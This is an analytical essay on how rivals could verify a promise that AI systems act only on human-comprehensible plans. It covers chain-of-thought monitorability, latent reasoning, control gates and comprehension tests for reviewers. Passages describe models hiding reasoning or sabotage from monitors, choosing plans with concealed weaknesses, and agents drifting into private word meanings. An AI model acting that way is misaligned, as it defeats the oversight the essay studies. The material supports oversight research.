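# Verifying that another party's AI systems act only on human-comprehensible plans

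## What the promise means and why it cannot be checked by counting

Verifying an agreement means finding out whether the other side keeps it. Two rival AI developers, whether companies or states, might promise each other that their AI systems will carry out only plans that people understand. AI may still draft the plans, and may do so better than any human could, but a person on the drafting side has to understand each plan before it takes effect. The inspected party is the one whose compliance is in doubt, and the inspector is its rival or a third party that both sides trust.

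Such a promise would suit rivals who fear both an accident resulting from an AI plan that nobody understood and the disadvantage of being careful alone. No two companies or states appear to have such an agreement in force. However, the companies that might sign one have begun to talk about restraint and make safety promises alongside their competitors. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported in mid-September that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agree that AI development needs to slow down. Later that month, six US companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31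 December.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea is older than these commitments. It comes from proposals that AI should make plans while people keep the decision to act on them. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, gave one version in early 2023 in *The Open Agency Model*. The dominant picture in AI safety research had long been a single agent that forms plans internally, where they may be unreadable and in effect secret, and then acts on them. Drexler proposed dividing the work. Some models generate many alternative plans on request, others criticise and compare them, and separate systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules. A follow-up essay, *Role Architectures*, adds that "choice is a human function", with AI helping to evaluate and explain. One very capable model could fill several of the AI roles. This division matters to an inspector because it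 produces a written plan before any action, which a person can stop and somebody else can later ask to see.

A footnote in Drexler's essay comes close to stating the promise as a rule. Drexler writes that plans "are not Transformer activations" (the numbers inside a model while it computes), and that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. The next machine in line must be able to interpret a plan to act on it. Humans may be able to interpret it too, "with caveats", and the promise depends on what those caveats are.

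Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, had earlier described agents he called approval-directed. For each possible action, such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. An action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the agent's decisions are only as good as the weaker of the two. Christiano also noted that an overseer may mistakenly rate an action highly because they don't understand it. A signature on a plan is therefore evidence of approval but not of understanding.

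Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to end in catastrophe, doubts that a plan people can check can also be powerful enough to matter. He argues that people want an AI's plan for a hard task because the AI knows things about the world that they do not. Without that knowledge, they could not have written the plan and cannot work out all its effects beforehand. Someone in the thirteenth century who saw an accurate drawing of an air conditioner would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics that nobody then knew. Yudkowsky concludes that if people can follow every effect of an AI's plans in some domain, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that domain.

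This seems right about plans that exploit regularities unknown to people. It is much weaker against plans that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a timetable that must satisfy 500 constraints. Yudkowsky was also writing about foreseeing all the results of a single act large enough to save the world. The promise would cover ordinary operations, and would require reviewers to understand a plan well enough to predict what it will do and why. Where the objection does hold, the promise is still meaningful, but keeping it means giving up useful plans. Christiano has illustrated the choice with an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse and give up many things AI could do for them. The restriction may therefore reduce performance, which gives each side a reason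 to cheat.

### A relation with four terms

Suppose that two rival states have made the promise and that it covers electricity. In one state, a grid operator carries out 1,000 AI-drafted plans a year to take lines out of service, start power stations and reset protective equipment. Twenty named reviewers approve these plans, and the other state supplies the inspector. This setting is realistic, as the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists critical national infrastructure among the high-stakes places where organisations may use AI agents. If one reviewer approves each plan, each reviewer handles 50 a year, or about one every four or five working days. If every plan needs two reviewers, each reviewer has a little over two working days per plan.

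One of the thousand plans is for repairing a high-voltage line. While the line is out of service, its load will spread over the neighbouring lines, one of which already runs near its limit. The plan has eleven switching steps. It also raises the output of a gas plant and changes the settings of relays, the devices that cut off a line when the current gets too high, at six substations. A reviewer who understands this plan can say in advance what each step will do, what would happen if the busiest neighbouring line failed during the repair, and why the relay settings have to change. Whether a reviewer can do this depends on more than the plan. The verdicts below are invented, but an engineer would probably find them plausible.

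| Reviewer | Time | Tools | Does the reviewer understand the plan? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protection engineer who knows this grid | Two days | Grid simulator | Yes |
| New recruit from the electricity-trading desk | Two days | Grid simulator | No: can follow the switching steps, cannot say why the relay settings change |
| Protection engineer who knows this grid | Ten minutes | Grid simulator | No: has time to simulate the normal case and none of the failures |
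| Protection engineer who knows this grid | Two days | Printed list of steps | No: cannot calculate where the load will go |

The plan is the same in every row, so calling it comprehensible is incomplete without specifying the reviewers, the time they have and the tools they use. A human-comprehensible plan is one that named reviewers, with stated time and tools, understand well enough to predict what it will do and why. An opaque plan is one that a party carries out even though its reviewers do not understand it that well.

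A party that can choose the reviewer, the time allowed and the tools after the event can often get whichever verdict it likes. If asked about a dubious plan, the grid operator could claim that its best engineer would understand it given a free fortnight, even though the recruit who reviewed it had ten minutes. The tools are the hardest term to define, because Drexler's scheme expects AI to help with the explaining. If a reviewer can answer questions about the repair only by passing them to a model, the model counts as a tool, but it is debatable whether the reviewer has understood anything.

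### What counting can settle

Other promises about AI concern quantities. Two states could agree to cap the number of AI chips in a data centre, or the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If a data centre holds 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, and they run at 40% of that speed for 90 days, they perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. Anyone working from the same records gets the same answer, including inspectors from two hostile states. Inspection may still be very hard, since the other side can hide a data centre or falsify the running times, but an inspector with complete access could determine whether the promise was kept.

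An inspector with complete access to the grid operator's files would have 1,000 plans and at least 1,000 signatures, but would still not know how many of the plans the signatories had understood. Having the inspector's own engineers read the plans would not help much. If they understood the repair plan with the time and tools they had, the signatories still might not have understood it.

Counting can still reveal some breaches. If the operator has promised two days of review for each plan, and the log shows one reviewer approving 40 plans in an afternoon, the inspector has found a breach without reading any of them. But a log showing two days of review for every plan would not prove that the review was proper, because a reviewer can spend two days on a plan and learn nothing. To find out whether it was, an inspector has to test what the reviewers know.

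### The plan, the reasoning and the actions

An inspector might examine the plan itself, the reasoning that produced it, or the actions that followed, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others. At the grid operator, the plan is the document with the eleven steps. The reasoning is whatever happened inside the AI system to produce that document, and the actions are the commands that reached the switches, relays and gas plant.

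A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the results of the layer below. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the text the model has written. A model with 100 layers can therefore take about 100 steps, each depending on the one before, before it must write something down. A calculation with 1,000 such steps has to pass through the text at least nine times. This text is the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes in ordinary language before it answers or acts. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it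 to the working a person jots down during a hard mathematics problem.

The chain of thought is an incomplete record of a model's reasoning. As Korbak and colleagues stress, a model may write out harmless-looking reasoning while the important part stays in its internal computation. The model's design also doesn't force it to use words with their usual meanings, although training on human writing strongly pushes it to do so.

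Latent reasoning, also called neuralese, is reasoning that stays in a model's internal numbers instead of being written as text. *What is neuralese?*, an essay that argues against its use, explains that at present a model writes out its reasoning in English, reads it back and continues. With latent reasoning, the model would instead produce and take in a long string of numbers, which can hold far more than an English sentence but which people cannot simply read.

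This became a public dispute in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in OpenAI's forthcoming model improved its performance but meant it would reveal less of its thinking. The technique, recurrent depth, runs the computation through some of the layers more than once. In the 100-layer example, a second pass through 50 of the layers would allow 150 steps before the model had to write anything. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, explains that this makes a model cheaper to run. It also leaves part of the reasoning outside natural language. Kahn quotes a former OpenAI safety researcher who said that, if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

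OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", according to Hashim. GPT-4 is a model from 2023 that could do little in a single pass. Researchers use the term opaque serial depth for roughly this quantity, the longest sequence of computing steps that a model can take without passing through readable text. Two engineers with the same blueprints would agree on it, as they would on a number of chips. This depth limits how much reasoning can go unwritten, but it does not show whether anyone at the grid operator understood the repair plan. *What is neuralese?* also objects that outsiders had no direct evidence for Pachocki's figure.

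Even a modest depth may now be enough for substantial reasoning. The AI Security Institute estimated how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that take about 6 minutes. In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI says that a core research goal is to preserve the monitorability of the chain of thought, meaning how well an observer can tell from that text what a model is doing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute's own summary, finds that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

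Latent reasoning does not by itself break the promise. Mathematicians can accept a proof without knowing how its author found it, and the protection engineer can understand the repair plan without knowing how the model arrived at it. But the word "why" can refer either to why the plan works, which the engineer can establish from the plan and a simulator, or to why the model chose it over the alternatives. If two sets of relay settings would both protect the line, the model might choose the set that leaves one substation easier to black out. A good reviewer might notice the weakness but assume it was accidental. If the model produces a chain of thought and the operator can read it, the reason for the choice might be stated there. But an operator that rents its model may have no raw reasoning to show an inspector, because vendors can withhold it for commercial reasons. *Beyond Training* (2026),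 which surveyed what AI vendors offered in May, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models give customers summaries of the reasoning instead of the original text, and that some Anthropic models omit the reasoning by default.

Actions leave traces outside the model, in meters and switch positions, so an outsider can often establish them with more confidence than anything else. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division for AI agents in general, where a monitor may review an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. But actions reveal little about whether the operator kept its promise until someone compares them with the plan. The operator's reviewers might understand the repair plan, but the control room might then send different relay settings. Or the control room might send exactly the commands in a plan that no reviewer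 had understood, in which case the operator has still broken its promise, even though the actions match the plan.

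## Wording the rule so that an inspector can check it

Two rivals could put the promise into writing in at least four ways, and an inspector would need different evidence for each. For the grid operator, the four might read like this:

| Kind of rule | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Understanding | The operator carries out a plan only if its reviewer understands it well enough to predict what it will do and why. |
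| Procedure | The operator carries out a plan only after a named reviewer has recorded a review of it. |
| Design | The operator uses no model whose developer built it to reason at length without writing the reasoning down. |
| Performance gate | The operator uses only models that have passed an agreed test of monitorability. |

Only the first wording is the promise itself. The other three substitute something that the drafters hope will be easier to check.

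### Rules about the reviewers

Under the rule on understanding, the best evidence of a breach would be a failed comprehension test by a reviewer who had approved the plan. The operator could dispute the result by arguing that the reviewer understood the repair plan in March but had forgotten the details by June, or that the inspector asked about failures no competent engineer would worry about. The reviewer would also have reason to dispute it, since their job may be at stake. Some of these objections would be fair, because there is no agreed pass mark for understanding a plan and the two sides would have to negotiate one. An operator that complied fully would have kept its promise by definition, but the inspector would still not know whether the plans were any good, because a reviewer can understand that a plan will overload a neighbour's line and approve it anyway.

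A breach of the rule on procedure is much easier to show. The control room's log records the time of each switching command, and the review record has the time of each approval. If a command went out at 09:14 under a plan that the reviewer approved at 11:30, the operator broke the rule. The operator might blame a faulty clock or say that the command belonged to a different plan, but engineers from both sides can usually settle such disputes. The rule's weakness is that an operator could comply by having people sign every plan on time without understanding any of them.

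### A rule about the model's design

Under a rule on design, the model's developer holds most of the evidence. A breach would be in the architecture, the way the developer has arranged the model's computing steps. The phrase "at length" is too vague for a treaty, so the drafters would want a number. Opaque serial depth is the obvious candidate, and Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives a way to calculate it.

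The same AI safety group, Redwood Research, wants companies to disclose this figure regularly. Under its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), a company could report depth as a multiple of the depth of some open-weight model (one that anyone can download and examine), calculated the same way. The rival states could then agree to limit any model that drafts grid plans to, say, twice the depth of a named open model. The proposal also covers unreleased research prototypes that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier.

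Developers guard their architectures closely, but Redwood Research argues that outside evaluators might not need to see them. Interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements to the evaluator could be enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similarly hopeful assessment of interviews and whistleblower programmes, which have strong precedent and can verify many kinds of claim.

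The developer could still dispute whether the rule applies to a particular technique. OpenAI denied that Astra was a neuralese model but did not deny that it used recurrence. Hashim reported that some critics objected to any step that might weaken monitoring. A numerical limit would have settled whether Astra complied, though people would still have argued about where to set it.

Even a model well under the depth limit might do important work that people can't see. Redwood Research warns that depth is an incomplete measure of hidden communication, because AI agents could pass each other parts of their internal working memory while adding little to the depth of the whole computation. An inspector would also have to check how the agents communicate. A design rule applies only to the AI system, so even full compliance would give the inspector no evidence about what the reviewers understood.

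### Readable reasoning, opaque plan

People can easily underestimate the gap between being able to read a model's reasoning and understanding its plan. Suppose the repair plan needs one relay setting at each of six substations, and each setting has ten possible values, which gives a million combinations. A model that does almost no latent reasoning tries 4,000 of them and writes a line of plain English about each. One combination fails because a fault near the third substation would take too long to clear, another because a relay would cut off a healthy line. The last one it tries passes every check, and the model puts it in the plan.

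A protection engineer who spends ten seconds on each line can read all of this in about eleven hours. The engineer then knows that one combination passed and 3,999 failed, and can use the simulator to check what would happen if a power line outside the model's checks went out of service. But the engineer may not be able to explain why the setting at the second substation was lowered instead of raised, because the model found the combination by trial and error and never wrote down a general reason for it. If the operator goes ahead anyway, it has carried out an opaque plan, even though anyone could read the model's reasoning.

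Researchers who study models' reasoning have faced a similar problem. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues write in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* that simply reading the chain of thought is one of the best safety techniques available but "isn't always enough". Many of their test problems involve predicting what a model will do next.

Words can also mislead a reader who follows every sentence. Baronchelli (2026) points out in *Neuralese in plain English* that groups of AI agents can develop their own shared meanings for ordinary words. If two planning agents came to use "stable" for a grid that is stable unless demand rises, a reviewer who read the word in its usual sense would approve a different plan from the one the agents had made. Baronchelli proposes reading agents' words alongside their actions to learn what the words have come to mean.

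### A gate, and the pressure to reinterpret it

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, made the clearest case for a performance gate in 2026, in the LessWrong thread *evhub's shortform*. Developers publish risk reports in which they argue that their models are safe enough to use. Hubinger wrote that the most important argument in these reports is that models cannot yet carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching them. That argument depends heavily on the chain of thought, since models still struggle to do anything so difficult without writing out the details. On this view, latent reasoning is harmful almost entirely because it could help a model hide sabotage. Defenders of latent reasoning tend to reply that better tools for reading a model's internals will make up for the loss of a readable chain of thought. Hubinger answered that, if so, they should be able to demonstrate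 it in tests.

Under the proposal, companies would agree to use a model internally only if it fails to complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor noticing, even when testers have worked hard to draw out its full ability. The monitor could use any tools the company uses in practice. The testers would check whether the model could fool the monitor, not whether it would choose to. If the model succeeded, the company could improve its monitoring or undo whatever had made the model harder to monitor. Hubinger suggested starting with something short of a full ban, perhaps a joint statement by the companies.

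Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, appears to have replied first, judging by the order of names in the thread's comment index. (Hubinger and Balesni both co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues.) Balesni tentatively preferred Hubinger's gate to no commitment, but thought a promise not to train neuralese models would be stronger, and asked whether companies could adopt both.

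Balesni's main reason was timing. By the time a company can test a finished model, many people have worked hard on it and the company has strong incentives to ship it. Someone must then judge whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, and whether the test resembles the way staff will really use the model. Balesni expected the pressure to bias such judgements towards deployment, and expected the same fight over every new model. Undoing the change could mean repeating an extremely expensive training run, so the company would probably settle for a half-measure, such as a little extra training meant to fix the problem. A design rule takes effect before the company has paid for the training run. Balesni also objected that tests cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already know to look for, while a chain of thought can reveal others.

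Hubinger thought it would be easier to get a company to drop a technique from its next training run once there was clear evidence of harm. Balesni doubted that the evidence would come in time, because a new design might barely change the first model but speed up improvement after that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models can now solve problems worth 10 minutes of human work without writing anything down. The old design adds 2 minutes per generation and the new one adds 3. After one generation the models reach 12 and 13 minutes, too small a difference for anyone to cancel a product. After four generations they reach 18 and 22, but by then the company has built everything around the new design.

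For an agreement between rivals, Balesni's point about timing seems decisive where the inspected party trains its own models. Colleagues who disagree about a test result can take the question to the same boss, but an inspector from a rival state has no shared authority to appeal to, and the people disputing the result would be the ones who stood to lose the model. The argument is weaker for the grid operator, which rents its model and could change supplier for far less than the cost of a new training run if the model failed the gate.

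Both sides can also dispute a score. As *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* points out, the score depends on the skill of the monitor reading the chain of thought as well as on the model's clarity, so a developer whose model fails can blame the monitor. The answer key may be wrong too, since it is often hard to tell from a model's output whether the model did what the monitor was supposed to detect. A rival could use the same two arguments to reject a pass. Even a pass that everyone accepted would show only that the model had trouble hiding sabotage under test conditions, and the model that tried 4,000 relay combinations in plain English might pass easily.

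Other commenters in the thread disagreed about whether drafters could define a design rule. One thought the term "neuralese" was too vague for binding rules. Another argued that the gradual drift of written reasoning into gibberish is hard to define, but that architectures with no limit on unwritten steps can be defined mathematically with precision, and so can be banned. The second commenter seems right, but such a ban would not prevent the drift.

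### Agreements to keep reasoning readable

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo, 2025), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had already examined who might make such an agreement. It treats readable reasoning as a coordination problem. Everyone might benefit if all developers kept it, but the only developer to keep it may lose to competitors with cheaper, less readable models. How much coordination this takes depends on how the "monitorability tax", a developer's overall cost of keeping its models monitorable, compares with the benefit to society.

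If keeping a model's reasoning readable puts companies at only a small disadvantage, they could agree to do it voluntarily. If the disadvantage is larger, a government could require readable reasoning from every sufficiently advanced model, or refuse to buy models without it. Governments would need an international agreement if they feared that such rules would drive research abroad or leave their own industry behind. Delaney and colleagues thought this would be difficult but possible if the United States and China both came to see chain-of-thought monitoring as key to safety. They sketch verification measures that could apply in all three cases, and urge governments to set up the infrastructure for verification before they have a policy to verify. They also want developers to publish the results of monitorability tests, and outside researchers to work on monitoring new architectures in case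 present ones can't be preserved.

Companies have made some progress on the voluntary part. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers create standard tests, report the results, and, all else being equal, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". OpenAI has committed to publishing monitorability results for its future frontier reasoning models for as long as this kind of monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. Neither the brief nor OpenAI's commitment requires a company to hold back a model that scores badly. There is also no common set of scores yet. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well a monitor detects problems, and how much the reasoning helps the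 monitor. The paper's audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

One of the institute's three authors was noticeably less confident when presenting the report to other AI safety researchers. The report had concentrated on new architectures, but as it was being finished, OpenAI and Apollo Research published passages of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model that were very hard to decipher, even though o3 didn't use a new architecture. The three had also asked an informal sample of technical people how much more efficient neuralese would be by the time AI matched human abilities in general. The median estimate was a factor of ten, with enormous variation, and the presenter guessed that anything above about three would probably make coordination fail. A temporary agreement could even backfire if its collapse led companies to put large amounts of computing power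 into the forbidden designs at once, causing a jump in capabilities.

A tenfold increase in cost would hurt some parties much more than others. If an unreadable model drafted grid plans for $100 each and a readable one charged $1,000, a national grid operator that needed 1,000 plans a year could afford the extra $900,000. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing could not accept a tenfold increase across its whole business, so an agreement limited to critical infrastructure looks much more achievable than one covering all AI development.

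### A clause for the grid operator

The two states could combine the rules on understanding and procedure in a clause like this one:

> 1. This clause covers every plan that would switch a transmission line, start or stop a power station, or change a relay setting, if an AI system chose any step or setting in the plan. Plans that depend on one another count as one plan. A changed plan is a new plan.
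> 2. One engineer from the list in the annex reviews each plan. Everyone on the list has worked on the protection or control of this grid for at least three years.
> 3. The reviewer has at least 16 working hours for each plan, free of other duties.
> 4. The reviewer may use the grid simulator, and may ask an AI system to explain the plan or look for faults in it. The operator keeps every question and answer.
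> 5. The reviewer approves the plan only if they can say, with the simulator but without AI help, what each step will do, what will happen if any neighbouring line fails, and why the plan needs each change.
> 6. The operator carries out no covered plan without this approval. In an emergency it may use a plan that a reviewer approved in advance, or one that people made without AI.

Most of the wording in the first paragraph is meant to prevent evasion. Otherwise, an operator could have a clerk retype an AI plan and call it human work, or split the eleven-step repair into eleven simple plans whose combined effect nobody reviews. The clause applies only if AI chose a step or setting, so it doesn't cover an engineer who uses a chatbot to correct a plan's spelling. Relays act within a fraction of a second, too fast for a human to approve each action, so the reviewer has to consider their automatic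 behaviour when approving the settings.

The time limit has to fit the number of engineers available. With one reviewer per plan, two-day reviews take up a little under half of the twenty engineers' working time. Adding a second reviewer would take up nearly all of it, so rivals who want two signatures would have to pay for more engineers or accept shorter reviews.

The fourth and fifth paragraphs are a compromise on AI help. Banning it would waste a good source of explanations and criticism, but allowing it throughout would leave the inspector unsure whether the reviewer's answers were their own. The clause therefore allows AI during the review and excludes it when the reviewer has to show what they have learned. The inspector could still dispute what counts as AI, particularly if the simulator's next version has a built-in assistant, so the annex should name the permitted version of the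 simulator as well as the engineers.

A design rule or a performance gate would need a separate clause that binds the developer, since an operator that rents its model cannot vouch for the architecture. If the developer is in a third country, both states may be unable to require its staff to give interviews.

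## Testing whether reviewers understand the plans they approve

An inspector can find out whether the grid operator's reviewers meet the clause's standard for approving a plan by giving them a comprehension test, in which they predict what approved plans will do, explain the steps and look for faults. For the repair of the high-voltage line, it might go like this:

1. The inspector arrives unannounced and draws plans at random from those that reviewers have approved but the control room has not yet carried out. The repair plan is one of them.
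2. The reviewer who approved it sits down with the plan and the grid simulator, but no AI and no phone, and answers 20 yes-or-no questions about what the plan would do if conditions changed. Would the busiest neighbouring line overload if demand rose by 10% after the fourth step? If the gas plant failed, would the relay at the second substation still clear a fault in time?
3. The reviewer explains why each major step is there, including why the relay setting at the second substation has to go down instead of up.
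4. The reviewer looks for faults in altered copies of the plan. One copy has two switching steps in the wrong order, another has a relay setting that is slightly too high, and a third has nothing wrong with it.
5. Engineers with similar training who have read only a one-page summary take the same test. They see the plan itself for the first time when they reach the altered copies.

Testing reviewers after they approve a plan but before the AI acts on it avoids disputes about what they have since forgotten. It also fits the commitment, which requires reviewers to understand a plan before it takes effect. The inspector has to keep altered copies of the plan well away from the control room, where somebody might carry one out.

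The prediction questions come from research on explaining AI models. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) described a test called forward simulation, in which people are given an explanation of a model and an input and must predict the model's output. Simulatability is how well people can do this. The right answer is whatever the model would produce, "regardless of the true output". If a model mistakes a photograph of a cat for a dog, a person who predicts "dog" has understood the model.

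The same rule should apply to plans. A reviewer who trusts the AI might answer every question by assuming that the plan works. If the repair plan would overload a line on a hot afternoon, this reviewer will answer the question about that afternoon wrong, so the inspector should include many conditions in which the plan does badly. Doshi-Velez and Kim also treated spotting a corrupted output as a form of simulation, which is similar to finding a fault in an altered plan.

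A reviewer with unlimited time could enter the conditions from each question into the simulator and copy down the result without understanding the plan. A limit of two minutes per question would leave time to simulate a few doubtful cases but not all of them. Explanations and planted faults are harder to look up this way.

### What a score of 15 out of 20 means

Someone who guesses on 20 yes-or-no questions will get about ten right and has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right. If all twenty of the operator's reviewers guessed, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one of them got 15 or more right.

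However, people who work on a grid don't have to guess. An engineer who had never opened the repair plan would know that taking a line out of service pushes load onto its neighbours. Also, if the right answer to 15 of the 20 questions happened to be "no, it would not overload", answering "no" to all 20 would be enough. The inspector can balance the yes and no answers but cannot remove general knowledge, so the summary group is needed for comparison. Its score shows how well someone can do with training and a one-page description, and only what the reviewers score above that is evidence that they studied the plan.

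Suppose that summary readers get 70% of the predictions right and that reviewers who understand the plan get 90%. Both figures are invented, but they show why the pass mark and the number of questions matter:

| Test | Chance that a guesser passes | Chance that a summary reader passes | Chance that a good reviewer passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 questions, pass mark 15 | 2% | 42% | 99% |
| 20 questions, pass mark 18 | 0.02% | 4% | 68% |
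| 100 questions, pass mark 81 | Almost zero | 1% | 99.8% |

A pass mark of 15 would fail nearly all guessers but pass four in ten people who had read only the summary. Raising it to 18 would fail about a third of the good reviewers, and the operator would be right to object. A hundred questions would separate good reviewers from summary readers almost perfectly, but only if each answer is independent of the others. A reviewer who has misunderstood the gas plant's role will get every question about it wrong, so the questions should be spread over at least five plans. Testing one reviewer on five plans could take months, so the inspector could instead pool the scores of several reviewers, though this would assess the operator rather than any one reviewer.

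The summary readers also need a reason to try. If they worked for the operator, they could deliberately answer badly to make its reviewers look better by comparison, so the inspector should recruit them from outside the operator or pay them for correct answers.

### How well people understand what machines make

The test is useful only if people can learn to understand strategies that a machine has found. Chess provides some evidence that they can. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, taught itself the game and plays it better than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its internal numbers for "concepts", patterns that lead to a particular plan of play. They kept concepts that contained something missing from human games and that they could teach to another AI program. Four grandmasters solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's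 calculations for them, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the study in effect tested simulatability.

All four grandmasters improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. Each faced only 12 or 16 puzzles at a time, and the gain of 6 points was a single puzzle. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 52. The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's calculations, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. They also describe a concept that one grandmaster apparently failed to learn. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards.

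Even after the lessons, some of the best players in the world failed to predict AlphaZero's choice more than half the time, even though the researchers had selected the concepts for being teachable. An inspector who expected reviewers to predict which plan an AI would choose would probably fail them all. The promise to act only on comprehensible plans requires less, because reviewers are given the plan and have to work out what it will do and why.

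AI developers can also train a model to produce work that is easier for people to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that a smaller model would accept, and a "sneaky" one to write wrong solutions that it would also accept. As training went on, people with limited time got better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. An inspector could use a sneaky model to plant faults that are much harder to find than two swapped steps.

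More recent evidence comes mainly from programming, where people often accept AI-written work and then have to work with it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the comprehension test. Each of the 35 participants, who were students, academics and professional developers, wrote one short program alone, produced another with an AI chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The experimenters then planted faults in all three. Participants found 88.5% of the faults in the code they had written themselves, 80% in the code they had produced with AI, and 66.9% in the code they had never seen.

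The participants behind the last figure were in much the same position as the summary readers, since they knew what the program was for but not how it worked. They still found two-thirds of the faults, so a reviewer who did as well on an altered plan might never have opened the original. False alarms and speed help to distinguish reviewers who read the original from those who didn't. About 13% of the places that participants marked in unseen code had nothing wrong, compared with 3% in the AI-assisted code. Participants also took about four minutes on the unseen code and two and a half on the AI-assisted code.

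The programs were tiny, and some participants expected the difference between AI-written and self-written code to grow with the size of the task. The test also partly measured memory, as participants said they had found over half the faults in their own code by remembering the original. Participants with more years of professional programming were slightly slower to find faults, while those who rated their own coding ability more highly were faster. The clause requires reviewers to have three years' experience, but years of experience may be a poor guide to who can review a plan.

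In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some used a coding agent that edited their files directly. Others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The agent's users built more accurate websites but did much worse on 12 questions about their own code, except on those about how the website would behave if a piece of code changed. Those are the closest to an inspector's prediction questions, so an inspector who had asked only those might have missed the gap in understanding.

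In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) found a hint of the opposite pattern. The 15 graduate students in their study performed better with an AI assistant but understood the code no better. Those whose performance improved most tended to get worse at explaining the existing code and predicting the effect of a change, though this could have been chance. Because the evidence is mixed on which questions expose poor understanding, the inspector should keep all three kinds.

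Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 developers a programming library they had never used. Those who had an AI assistant scored 17% lower on a quiz everyone took without AI. The biggest gap was on questions about finding errors, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. This is a reason to test reviewers with planted faults.

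Most people in these studies had no duty to understand anything, whereas the operator's reviewers would have two days and jobs that depend on understanding the plan, so they should do better. Careful review seems to help a little. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, the seven people who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, against 62% for the six who accepted them automatically, although the careful ones also knew more to begin with. But poor understanding can go unnoticed for a long time while things go well. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, describes a student whose AI-written code worked well until it needed changes, when the student struggled to understand even its simplest syntax. Reviewers' poor understanding of a grid plan can likewise stay hidden until a line fails.

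Asking reviewers to rate how well they understand each plan would be much easier than testing them. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) lists such ratings among four common ways of measuring whether people understand code. The ratings have some value. Oertel and colleagues found that participants took about 20% less time per fault for each extra point they gave their own understanding on a five-point scale. But 18 of 33 participants gave the same rating to the code they had written and the code they had produced with AI. The participants also had nothing to gain by lying, unlike a reviewer whose approval is in question.

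### Correct, checked and not understood

The operator might argue that nobody needs to understand a plan if a computer has checked it. Mathematicians recently had to consider a similar question. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's Claude model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independently written checkers had accepted it. In the same statement, they looked forward to work that will help explain the proof's new ideas.

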